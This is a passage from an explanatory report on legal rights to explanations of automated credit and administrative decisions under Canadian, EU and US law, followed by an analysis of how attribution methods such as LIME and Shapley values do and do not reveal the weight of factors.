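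Canadian courts do not appear to have dealt with a case in which the reasons themselves gave grounds to think that software had made a decision unreasonable or unfair. Administrative Law Matters identified none. Chinook's risk indicators could give rise to such a case. According to expert evidence in *Mehrara*, algorithms look for patterns in past applications with known bad outcomes, such as when officers later found that a study permit holder had misrepresented something. Justice Battista thought that problematic indicators could raise concerns about bias or improper considerations, although there was also evidence of safeguards against this. Because the file showed "N/A" for risk indicators, he didn't have to decide how a court should review them.

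## Explanation duties in credit scoring

Judicial review covers public bodies, so a person refused by a bank or phone company usually can't use it to find out why. Credit and data protection laws give her a right to an explanation instead. In the EU this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in the United States from Regulation B. Neither clearly requires a company to reveal its coefficients, but a reviewer can sometimes infer a good deal about the weights from the explanations companies must give.

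### Who decides, the scorer or the lender?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds on them, and Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

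Credit agencies fit awkwardly into this scheme. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known agency, calculates a score, and a bank or landlord then decides how to use it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on netzpolitik.org, describes how this sent refused customers back and forth. The bank pointed to the score, and SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a probability.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in the case of a man who had failed to get credit because of his SCHUFA score and wanted the agency to explain its logic and erase data about him. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the case. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It left national courts to decide case by case whether a bank does so, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining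 Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out, and did not assume that banks generally do.

A reviewer in the EU may therefore need to know both how much the score counted in the lender's decision and how much each factor counted in the score. The customer's right to an explanation of the score depends on how much the lender relied on it.

### A score that did not fit the refusal

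*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) is the leading ruling on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

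Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little, saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough, so CK took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court.

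More seriously, the judges there noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment that lost her the contract showed the opposite. Dun & Bradstreet seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

Even if the agency had weighted the factors equally, telling CK so would have explained little, because factors with equal coefficients can contribute unequally. If the coefficients in the earlier loan example were equal, the applicant's payment record would still have no effect because it matches the average, while her card use and credit history would both count against her.

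The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. He listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With those, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna judges agreed that no one could verify the explanation without all of this. They asked the CJEU whether Article 15(1)(h) required the agency to disclose it, and what should happen if the material included trade secrets or other people's data.

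### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU confirmed that the GDPR gives a person the right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form they can understand. The person needs this explanation to contest the decision, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse it.

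The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It considered neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna judges might instead accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

The Court also held that CK was entitled to see the profile Dun & Bradstreet supplied to the phone company, if the agency had not already given it to her. The agency had to explain how it had reached the result that the phone company relied on, and why this differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent her. Even a clear explanation of a different calculation does not meet the duty. The Court's use of "actually" therefore means that the explanation must be close to faithful, in the sense used earlier.

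The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. That person is in a stronger position than Eric Loomis was in Wisconsin, where the court upheld his sentence without ordering anyone to reveal the weights.

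### What this gives a reviewer about weight

Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU before it ruled, was more explicit than the Court. He thought the information should describe the criteria "and their weighting", though not the algorithm. He drew on official guidelines that recommend giving the weight of factors "on an aggregate level", which would be closer to FICO's published percentages than to an account of one person's refusal. He also wanted the person to be able to check that the method and criteria led to the result.

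The Court agreed with him about the right to an explanation but did not repeat his wording on weighting or his test of a verifiable causal link. According to the provisional English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's unofficial press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used". A list of inputs might satisfy the narrower wording read alone, but it would be difficult to explain the principles actually applied without some indication of what mattered most.

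The Court's suggestion about changes in the data is more helpful than it may look. It concerns influence, and for a points formula it can reveal a lot about the coefficients too. The applicant in the loan example, with ratings of 6 for payment record, 3 for card use and 2 for credit history, was 130 points short of the pass mark. Suppose the lender tells her the following, with her other ratings unchanged in each case:

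- a payment rating of 10 would have been enough, but 9 would not
- a card use rating of 8 would have been enough, but 7 would not
- no rating for credit history would have been enough.

Raising payment record from 6 to 10 takes four steps, which cover the shortfall. Three steps do not, so each step is worth at least 130 ÷ 4 = 32.5 points and less than 130 ÷ 3 ≈ 43.3. For card use, five steps are enough and four are not, so the coefficient is at least 26 and less than 32.5. Eight steps on credit history are too few, so that coefficient is below 16.25. The true values are 35, 30 and 15. She could put the three coefficients in the right order even if she did not know the size of the shortfall.

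This works only because each step on a factor is worth the same number of points for everyone. If card use counted more for people with short credit histories, the same three statements would describe this applicant but perhaps nobody else. She could still act on them, and might have grounds for a challenge, but she could not infer a general weight from them.

CK also has to trust that the statements are true. The Vienna judges had asked whether a court or authority should independently check the accuracy of information too sensitive to give to CK. The CJEU's answer covers only the balancing of interests. A data protection authority can obtain the information it needs for its work under Article 58 of the GDPR, so it could check the accuracy itself. CK could do so only if the Vienna court gave her more information than the CJEU's examples include.

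### German and Austrian rulings since 2025

Blasek (2025), in slides for a law conference, recalls that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's formula, the weighting of its elements and its comparison groups as trade secrets under an older data protection statute. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company can no longer refuse to explain simply because the information is secret, and litigants now dispute whether the customer has a right to this kind of explanation at all.

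Some courts have read the law narrowly. In a preliminary order of January 2026, the OLG Bamberg, a higher regional court in Bavaria, took the view that producing or passing on a score is not enough for a claim under Article 22 (*Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026). It considered that the automated decision must take effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. In Austria, a party asked the Supreme Administrative Court whether Article 15(1)(h) requires a specific decision, or only that the party might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one. The court held in June that the right applies only where there is an automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

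The most important case so far involved four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. In 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden ruled that SCHUFA should have told them how it weighted the factors. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside on 21 October 2026. The Dresden judges had not established that the scores had harmed the claimants, for example by causing them to lose a contract, and must now examine whether they did.

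The federal judges made it easier to prove that a credit score was decisive. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, a customer needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. The netzpolitik.org commentator calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Customers no longer have to obtain a bank's internal documents, which was nearly impossible.

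The presumption settles how much weight the score had without measuring it. A bank may have asked for a score and then refused the loan because the applicant earned too little. *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score* (dpa-AFX, 2026) notes that SCHUFA has no information about income, so the score could not have reflected it. Timing alone would not distinguish that refusal from one that the score caused. The presumption is a sensible way to decide who should lose when evidence is missing, and Lord Sales proposed something similar for public bodies in Britain. But a reader of the judgment should not take the presumption as a finding about how the bank decided.

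If the Dresden court finds that the claimants have the right, SCHUFA's 2023 replies were inadequate. They contained tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred customers to a website for the rest. SCHUFA would have to say more about its logic and the factors that influenced the score. The Federal Court does not seem to have decided whether this must include a figure for each factor.

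The ruling does not help customers who have not yet lost a contract, and the netzpolitik.org commentator objects that it prevents people from checking a score before it does damage. A new German law that takes effect on 20 November 2026 should help these customers. Reuters reports that it will require SCHUFA to explain its calculation methods transparently, whether or not the score has had bad consequences. EU legislators were also still negotiating changes to the GDPR itself in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

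SCHUFA has replaced the disputed method with a score that adds up points for twelve criteria, including the age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card and any payment problems. It has offered the new score since 17 March 2026 and plans to retire the old ones completely by the end of 2028. Scores range from 100 to 999, and 779 or more counts as "excellent". A reviewer can check a sum of points far more easily than a probability from an undisclosed model. But a customer who sees that she received 40 points for her oldest credit card can't tell whether the card helped or hurt her unless she also knows how many points were available or how many points other people get.

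### Principal reasons under US law

Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals for decades. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* covers both business and consumer credit. Under section 1002.9, a lender that refuses an application must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Citing internal policy or writing that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

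The official commentary adds rules for scoring systems. The lender may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It has to name the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant would not see the connection with credit. There is no limit on the number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

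A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve's guide to the Act, the lender must then disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four. A lender cannot satisfy Regulation B, which requires reasons for the refusal, by copying these factors, because it may have refused the loan for something that is not in the credit report, such as a short time in the applicant's current job.

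The American duty is more definite than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but also more limited. The applicant receives a short list of reasons without having to prove that a score was decisive, but nobody has to tell her how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the result.

### How lenders choose the reasons

Lenders usually give the reasons as *reason codes*, which are standard phrases such as "length of time accounts have been established". To choose them in a points system, the lender first calculates the average points that a reference group received for each factor. It subtracts the applicant's points from that average to get her shortfall, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

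Under the commentary, lenders may use either reference group from the earlier loan example: all applicants, or applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. They may also use any method that gives results substantially similar to those from either group.

Suppose an applicant receives 70 points for payment history, 45 for card use and 15 for account age. (These are final points, with the coefficients already applied.)

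| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 92 | 22 |
| Card use | 45 | 60 | 15 | 51 | 6 |
| Account age | 15 | 36 | 21 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 171 | 41 | 162 | 32 |

When she is compared with all applicants, her main problem is account age, followed by card use and payment history. The order reverses when she is compared with those who narrowly passed, although the coefficients are the same.

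Both rankings are reasonable, but they compare the applicant with different groups. People who only just passed mostly had young accounts too, but made up for it by paying on time, so payment history separates her from them. Applicants in general have much older accounts, so her account age is the most unusual thing about her compared with that group.

The choice of group affects every refusal the lender makes. A shortfall is the group's average minus the applicant's points, so changing the group changes each factor's shortfall by the difference between the two averages, which is the same for every applicant. Here, switching from all applicants to those who just passed adds 17 points to the shortfall on payment history and subtracts 17 from the shortfall on account age, a relative change of 34 points. A regulator who found that one lender cited account age much more often than another could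 not conclude that it gave account age more weight, because the two lenders might use different groups.

If a scorecard has only three factors, a lender might list them all, and the choice of group would affect only their order. But scorecards often have a dozen or more factors, and then the choice of group can determine whether a factor appears on the notice.

The applicant cannot tell from either list what would have got her the loan. Improving the top factor might not have reversed the refusal, as with the short credit history in the earlier example. She could find out what would have reversed it from the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

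A reviewer who has the applicant's points, the group averages and the lender's method can recalculate the reasons in a few minutes. If the record contains only the notice, she can check whether the applicant's accounts are new, but not whether account age should have been listed first. The record also needs the date of the averages, because the commentary lets lenders calculate them either while developing the system or while using it. A notice sent this year may therefore compare the applicant with people who applied several years ago.

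### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

With a complex model, the lender has no points to compare and must first use an attribution method to estimate what each factor contributed. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them easily. It also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from its sample form if that phrase did not reflect the actual reason.

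The CFPB has withdrawn both. Its online list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for the first and still included it in June 2026. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the second among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew together.

Losing the circulars has a limited practical effect because they interpreted Regulation B and did not create the duty to give reasons. The regulation and its official commentary still require specific reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and neither contains an exception for machine learning. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons therefore still can't comply. Losing the requirement to validate post-hoc explanations matters more. The regulation requires accurate reasons but does not specify how to test an attribution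 method, and the commentary's two reference groups were designed for systems that award points.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a person took part in the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) sets out the Act's text alongside the amendments that the Commission first proposed. This right, in Article 86, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

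The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has the duty to explain. For a refused loan, that would normally be the bank, not the credit agency.

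Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the score determined the decision, the applicant can use the GDPR. If a loan officer considered the score together with the applicant's income and reached her own decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may give the applicant nothing, and Article 86 becomes useful. Article 86 also comes closer than the other duties to requiring the lender to disclose how much the score counted in its decision, because the lender has to explain the system's role. The lender could probably do this in words rather than numbers, for example by explaining that its staff may approve a loan despite a low score but rarely do. Article 86 doesn't mention the weights of individual factors.

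It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date and postponed only particular obligations and types of system. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for high-risk systems under Annex III. If the rule that classifies a credit model as high-risk does not apply until then, Article 86 cannot cover credit models before that date either. A bank is likely to make this argument against an applicant who relies on Article 86 sooner.

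## What calculated attributions can recover about weight

A lender that uses a trained model needs a second program to give each factor a share of the decision, called an *attribution*. The two leading methods, LIME and Shapley values, need only the model's outputs for a range of inputs, so they work even if nobody can read the model. An attribution is usually a contribution in the sense used earlier, but people often read it as a guide to what would have changed the outcome.

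### LIME: a simple formula near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain single predictions from any model. For a refused loan, the program would:

- make many altered copies of the application, changing or removing some factors in each
- run the lender's model on every copy
- score each copy by how closely it resembles the real application
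- fit a linear formula, with only a few factors, that matches the model's outputs as well as possible, especially on the closest copies.

The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. If f is the lender's model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its closeness score, the program looks for the formula g that makes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

as small as possible. The lender's model may be full of curves and jumps, but a straight line may describe it quite well in the neighbourhood of one applicant.

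LIME can be very useful for spotting an irrelevant factor. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program correctly sorted 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

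Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the program can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies. The coefficients also depend partly on chance, because the copies are a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty of its own. A lender that wants reviewers to be able to reproduce the coefficients would have to keep the copies or the settings that generated them.

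Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call this kind of explanation a rationalisation. They point out that if LIME explains a refusal to an applicant called Steve, the coefficients would be different for another applicant, Stacey, because a linear formula can match a nonlinear model only near one applicant's data. The difference alone is a weak objection, since even a points scorecard gives different contributions for different people. It matters more if the lender uses Steve's coefficients to tell him how much extra income would have got him the loan, because the required income may be so far from his own that the formula no longer matches the model.

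### Shapley values: an average over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain or cost among the people responsible for it. Babic and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob sharing a $20 ride. Alice has the better passenger rating, so her trip costs $10 if she books first, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his trip costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of the $10 and $5 she adds in the two orders, or $7.50. Bob's is $12.50.

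To explain a decision, the program treats the factors as the passengers and the model's output as the fare. It starts with none of the applicant's details, reveals them one at a time, and notes how much each one moves the output. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. For factor i among n factors, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

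where the sum covers every set S of the other factors. The term v(S) is the output the model would be expected to give if only the factors in S were known, so the second bracket is what factor i adds to them. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. They showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of their general type with three properties:

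- The attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output for this person.
- A factor that is absent gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reaches the same uniqueness result from formal definitions. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if the closeness scores follow one particular formula. LIME's usual scores do not follow it, so its attributions may lack the first or third property.

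Uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what v(S) means. The lender must choose a reference group to stand in for the details that the program has not yet revealed. It must also decide whether those details should vary independently or stay consistent with the ones already revealed. Keeping them consistent is how a factor with a coefficient of zero could receive substantial credit in the linear model described earlier.

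The calculation can also be very large. The 21 factors in AlMarri and colleagues' LendingClub model form about two million possible sets. Programs therefore usually take a sample of the sets or use a shortcut designed for one type of model.

### Two flags and two rules

Suppose a lender's system looks for two warning flags, a recent missed payment and an address it cannot verify. Rule A refuses an application only if both flags are present, while Rule B refuses it if at least one is. Either rule would refuse an applicant who has both flags.

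| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | Approve | Approve |
| Missed payment only | Approve | Refuse |
| Unverified address only | Approve | Refuse |
| Both flags | Refuse | Refuse |
| Shapley value of each flag | ½ | ½ |
| Result if she loses one flag | Approve | Refuse |

We calculate the Shapley values by counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, with an applicant with no flags as the reference point. Under rule A, the first flag added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each flag comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is (0 + 1) / 2 = ½. Under rule B, the first flag added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each flag also averages ½.

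Suppose the missed payment belonged to another customer. Correcting the file would get her the loan under rule A but make no difference under rule B. An English judge asking whether the outcome would have been substantially different without the error would give opposite answers under the two rules, and the Shapley values would not help the judge decide.

The difference disappears because a Shapley value averages the effect a flag has alone and the effect it adds when the other flag is already present. These effects are 0 and 1 under rule A, and 1 and 0 under rule B. A single number can describe how much a factor counted only if the factors do not interact, because the two effects are then equal.

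Simple models can also have interactions. Both rules are equivalent to a scorecard that gives one point for each flag, with refusal at two points under rule A and at one point under rule B. The flags do not interact in the score, because their points are added, but the cut-off makes them interact in the decision.

A different reference point would not solve the problem. If the reference is all applicants and each flag appears independently in one application in ten, each flag gets 0.495 under rule A and 0.405 under rule B. The figures differ only because rule B refuses more people in the reference group (19%, against 1%), so there is less of this refusal left to explain. A reader still cannot tell from them what would happen if the applicant lost one flag.

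LIME can give the two rules different coefficients, but the size of the difference depends on how it scores each copy's closeness to the real application. Suppose the program tries all four combinations of flags. If it scores them as equally close, each flag gets a coefficient of ½ under both rules. If it halves the score for every flag removed, each flag gets ⅔ under rule A and ⅓ under rule B. As the program concentrates on closer copies, the coefficients approach 1 under rule A and 0 under rule B. Those values correctly describe the effect of removing one flag, but they don't show what each flag would do alone.

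### Why a contribution may not predict the effect of a change

The two-flag example has only yes-or-no factors. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result for factors such as income that can take many values. It covers any method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output for the reference group.
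- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate one-factor formulas, each factor gets the attribution it would get from its own formula alone.

Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each factor along a path from a reference case to the actual case.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if the factor changed slightly, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. No method of inferring the answer from the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss across all the models she might face.

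A model whose only factor is income shows why. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. If two such models both give her a score of 60 and have an average of 50, both attribute +10 to her income. Yet near her income, the first model's scores could rise with income while the second model's fall. At other incomes, the scores can differ in any way that keeps both averages at 50. Someone who knows only the +10 can't tell which model produced it.

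The result requires that the factor can vary on both sides of the applicant's value, that some of the reference group lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to take almost any shape. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a guarantee can fail in theory without causing much trouble in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved one factor up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the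 output was unusually sensitive to that factor.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple measures of the model's slope did much better on some tables but failed on others, and nobody could have known in advance which would work. The tested models were mostly small networks and did not include boosted trees such as LightGBM, so the exact results may not carry over to lenders' models. The results are still strong evidence against assuming that a large contribution means a large influence.

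The contribution itself is still correct. In the example, income did put the applicant 10 points above the average. The mistake is to use that figure as advice, as in the credit letter described earlier.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to determine, with more than 90% reliability, whether a 5% change in a group of ten factors can move the output by more than 1%, even assuming the output can't change faster than the factors do. Testing one specific change takes only one extra run.

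### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen this. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

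Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were tables, one of German loan applicants and one of defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. The other two contained news articles and photographs, respectively. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 factors, than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. They disagreed even more on the news articles, where each word was a factor. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On the photographs, LIME and a Shapley method agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 means identical rankings), but the methods that rated individual pixels disagreed strongly.

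Some of these disagreements are probably not errors. The study included four methods based on the *gradient*, which is how fast the output rises as a factor rises. The plain gradient paired with a smoothed version of it, and Integrated Gradients paired with the gradient multiplied by the factor's value. The methods within each pair agreed strongly, but the two pairs disagreed strongly on the tables.

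In the three-factor loan score, the plain gradient for each factor is its coefficient, which is 35 for payment record, 30 for card use and 15 for credit history. Integrated Gradients, measured from the average applicant, gives these factors contributions of 0, −120 and −60. Payment record therefore ranks first by gradient and last by size of contribution. Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure different kinds of weight.

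Users do not seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, about 25 researchers and data scientists were shown pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Krishna and colleagues classified 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements as either arbitrary rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. A reviewer is even worse off when a lender's record gives attributions without naming the method.

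*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might reduce users' confusion, but agreement doesn't make an explanation sufficient. For example, Shapley values and the equal-closeness version of LIME agree perfectly about the two flags, but neither shows whether removing one flag would reverse the refusal.

Retraining can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines strongly correlated factors, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points may perform equally well but rank these factors in opposite orders. So a ranking of all the factors can't both match the model it explains and stay the same after retraining. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proposes averaging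 the attributions over at least 25 models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable factors tied.

This is a reason to be wary of general claims such as "income is our most important factor". It matters less when reviewing a past decision, because only one of those models made it. An average over 25 models would mostly describe the 24 that played no part in the refusal, so a reviewer needs the stored version of the one that did. The preprint should also be read with some caution because it misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Shapley values have both.

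### Explanations from an interested party

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the usefulness of an explanation depends on who provides it. Everyone wants the most informative explanation when engineers debug their own model, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

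They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This goes too far if it means there is nothing to be right or wrong about, since what the model would do with any given input is a fact. The table of the two rules contains every such fact about the flags, yet there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between the flags. A bank can therefore choose the division that suits it without stating anything false. A provider can also make explanations look acceptable while the decisions rest on something else.

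An outside examiner would have to run the model even to check that an explanation has any connection with it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding out whether a bank discriminates, but when the complaint is about the explanation itself, the examiner has to compare the explanation with the model. This was the case for CK, whom Dun & Bradstreet told about a calculation that did not match the refusal she had received.

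Babic and colleagues prefer to ask whether a decision is justified rather than how the model reached it. They compare this to an appeal, in which the higher court looks for errors and tests the stated reasons without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. An organ allocation system, for example, would have to produce a morally acceptable distribution. This approach could settle whether a decision was right, or at least defensible, but not whether the reasons in the record were the ones that produced it. A justification written after a challenge would also face the same objection as the Commission's new argument in *Chenery*.

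### Models that people can read directly

Much of this difficulty comes from explaining one model with another. Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If a score is linear and the factors vary independently in the calculation, each Shapley value is exactly the coefficient times the difference from the reference rating, as in the earlier loan example. The calculation needs no sampling or approximation, and anyone with the formula can check the result. The same is true of a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor. Each factor's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height for the reference group.

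The lender still has to choose the reference group, and could choose one that produces more convenient reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests. The contributions are also exact only for the score. A cut-off can make factors interact in the decision even when they do not interact in the score, as in the example of the two flags.

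A reviewer who has the rule can deal with that, because she can look up what happens when either flag is missing and does not need a single number for each. The same applies to a short decision tree. But a model with a simple form can still be too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can make sense of a linear formula in which hundreds or thousands of factors matter, even if they can see every coefficient.

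The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. On smaller tables, readable models may lose little or no accuracy. Bordt and colleagues compared linear regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a standard diabetes dataset. The two performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of their predictions. On a breast cancer dataset, both types of model had similarly low error.

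These two small medical datasets do not establish how much accuracy, if any, a lender would lose by using a readable model. A lender can measure this fairly easily by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing their errors on loans kept out of training. It would also have to look at who bears the errors, since two models that are equally accurate overall may wrongly refuse different people. If the readable model does as well, there is little reason to use a model that needs a second program to explain it.

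Babic and colleagues caution that a simple, readable model that is as accurate as a complex one can be very difficult to find and in some cases may not exist. They consider the problem worst for text and images, where a complex model may draw on thousands of details that nobody has reduced to a short list of factors. A lender that decides from a table of ratings has a much better chance of finding such a model than a welfare office that decides from letters and medical reports.

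In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts that a decision tree cannot simply replace a language model, and proposes a mixed system for such cases. A language model would read a benefit claim and extract facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of factors linked by explicit probabilities, would then do the reasoning, and a language model would put the result into words. Experts would set up the network beforehand, so a claimant could challenge a particular link or probability.

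Leonelli's proposal is a design, and he has not measured its accuracy. He calls the step from text to facts its most uncertain part. If the language model wrongly recorded a claimant as employed, a reviewer could see exactly how much the error counted in the network's result. She could correct the error by checking the claimant's documents, but she could not learn from the network why the language model had misread them.

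## Inferring weights from many decisions

A reviewer can also start from a large number of decisions and work out which weights would best explain them. If a lender refuses people with late payments far more often than otherwise identical people without them, late payments affect its decisions, whatever reasons it gives. Regression, a standard statistical technique, turns many such comparisons into an *inferred weight* for each factor, which the reviewer can compare with the stated reasons. The reviewer doesn't need to see inside the decision-maker, so the method also works on people, and psychologists used it to study doctors and stockbrokers in the 1960s.

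### How the method works

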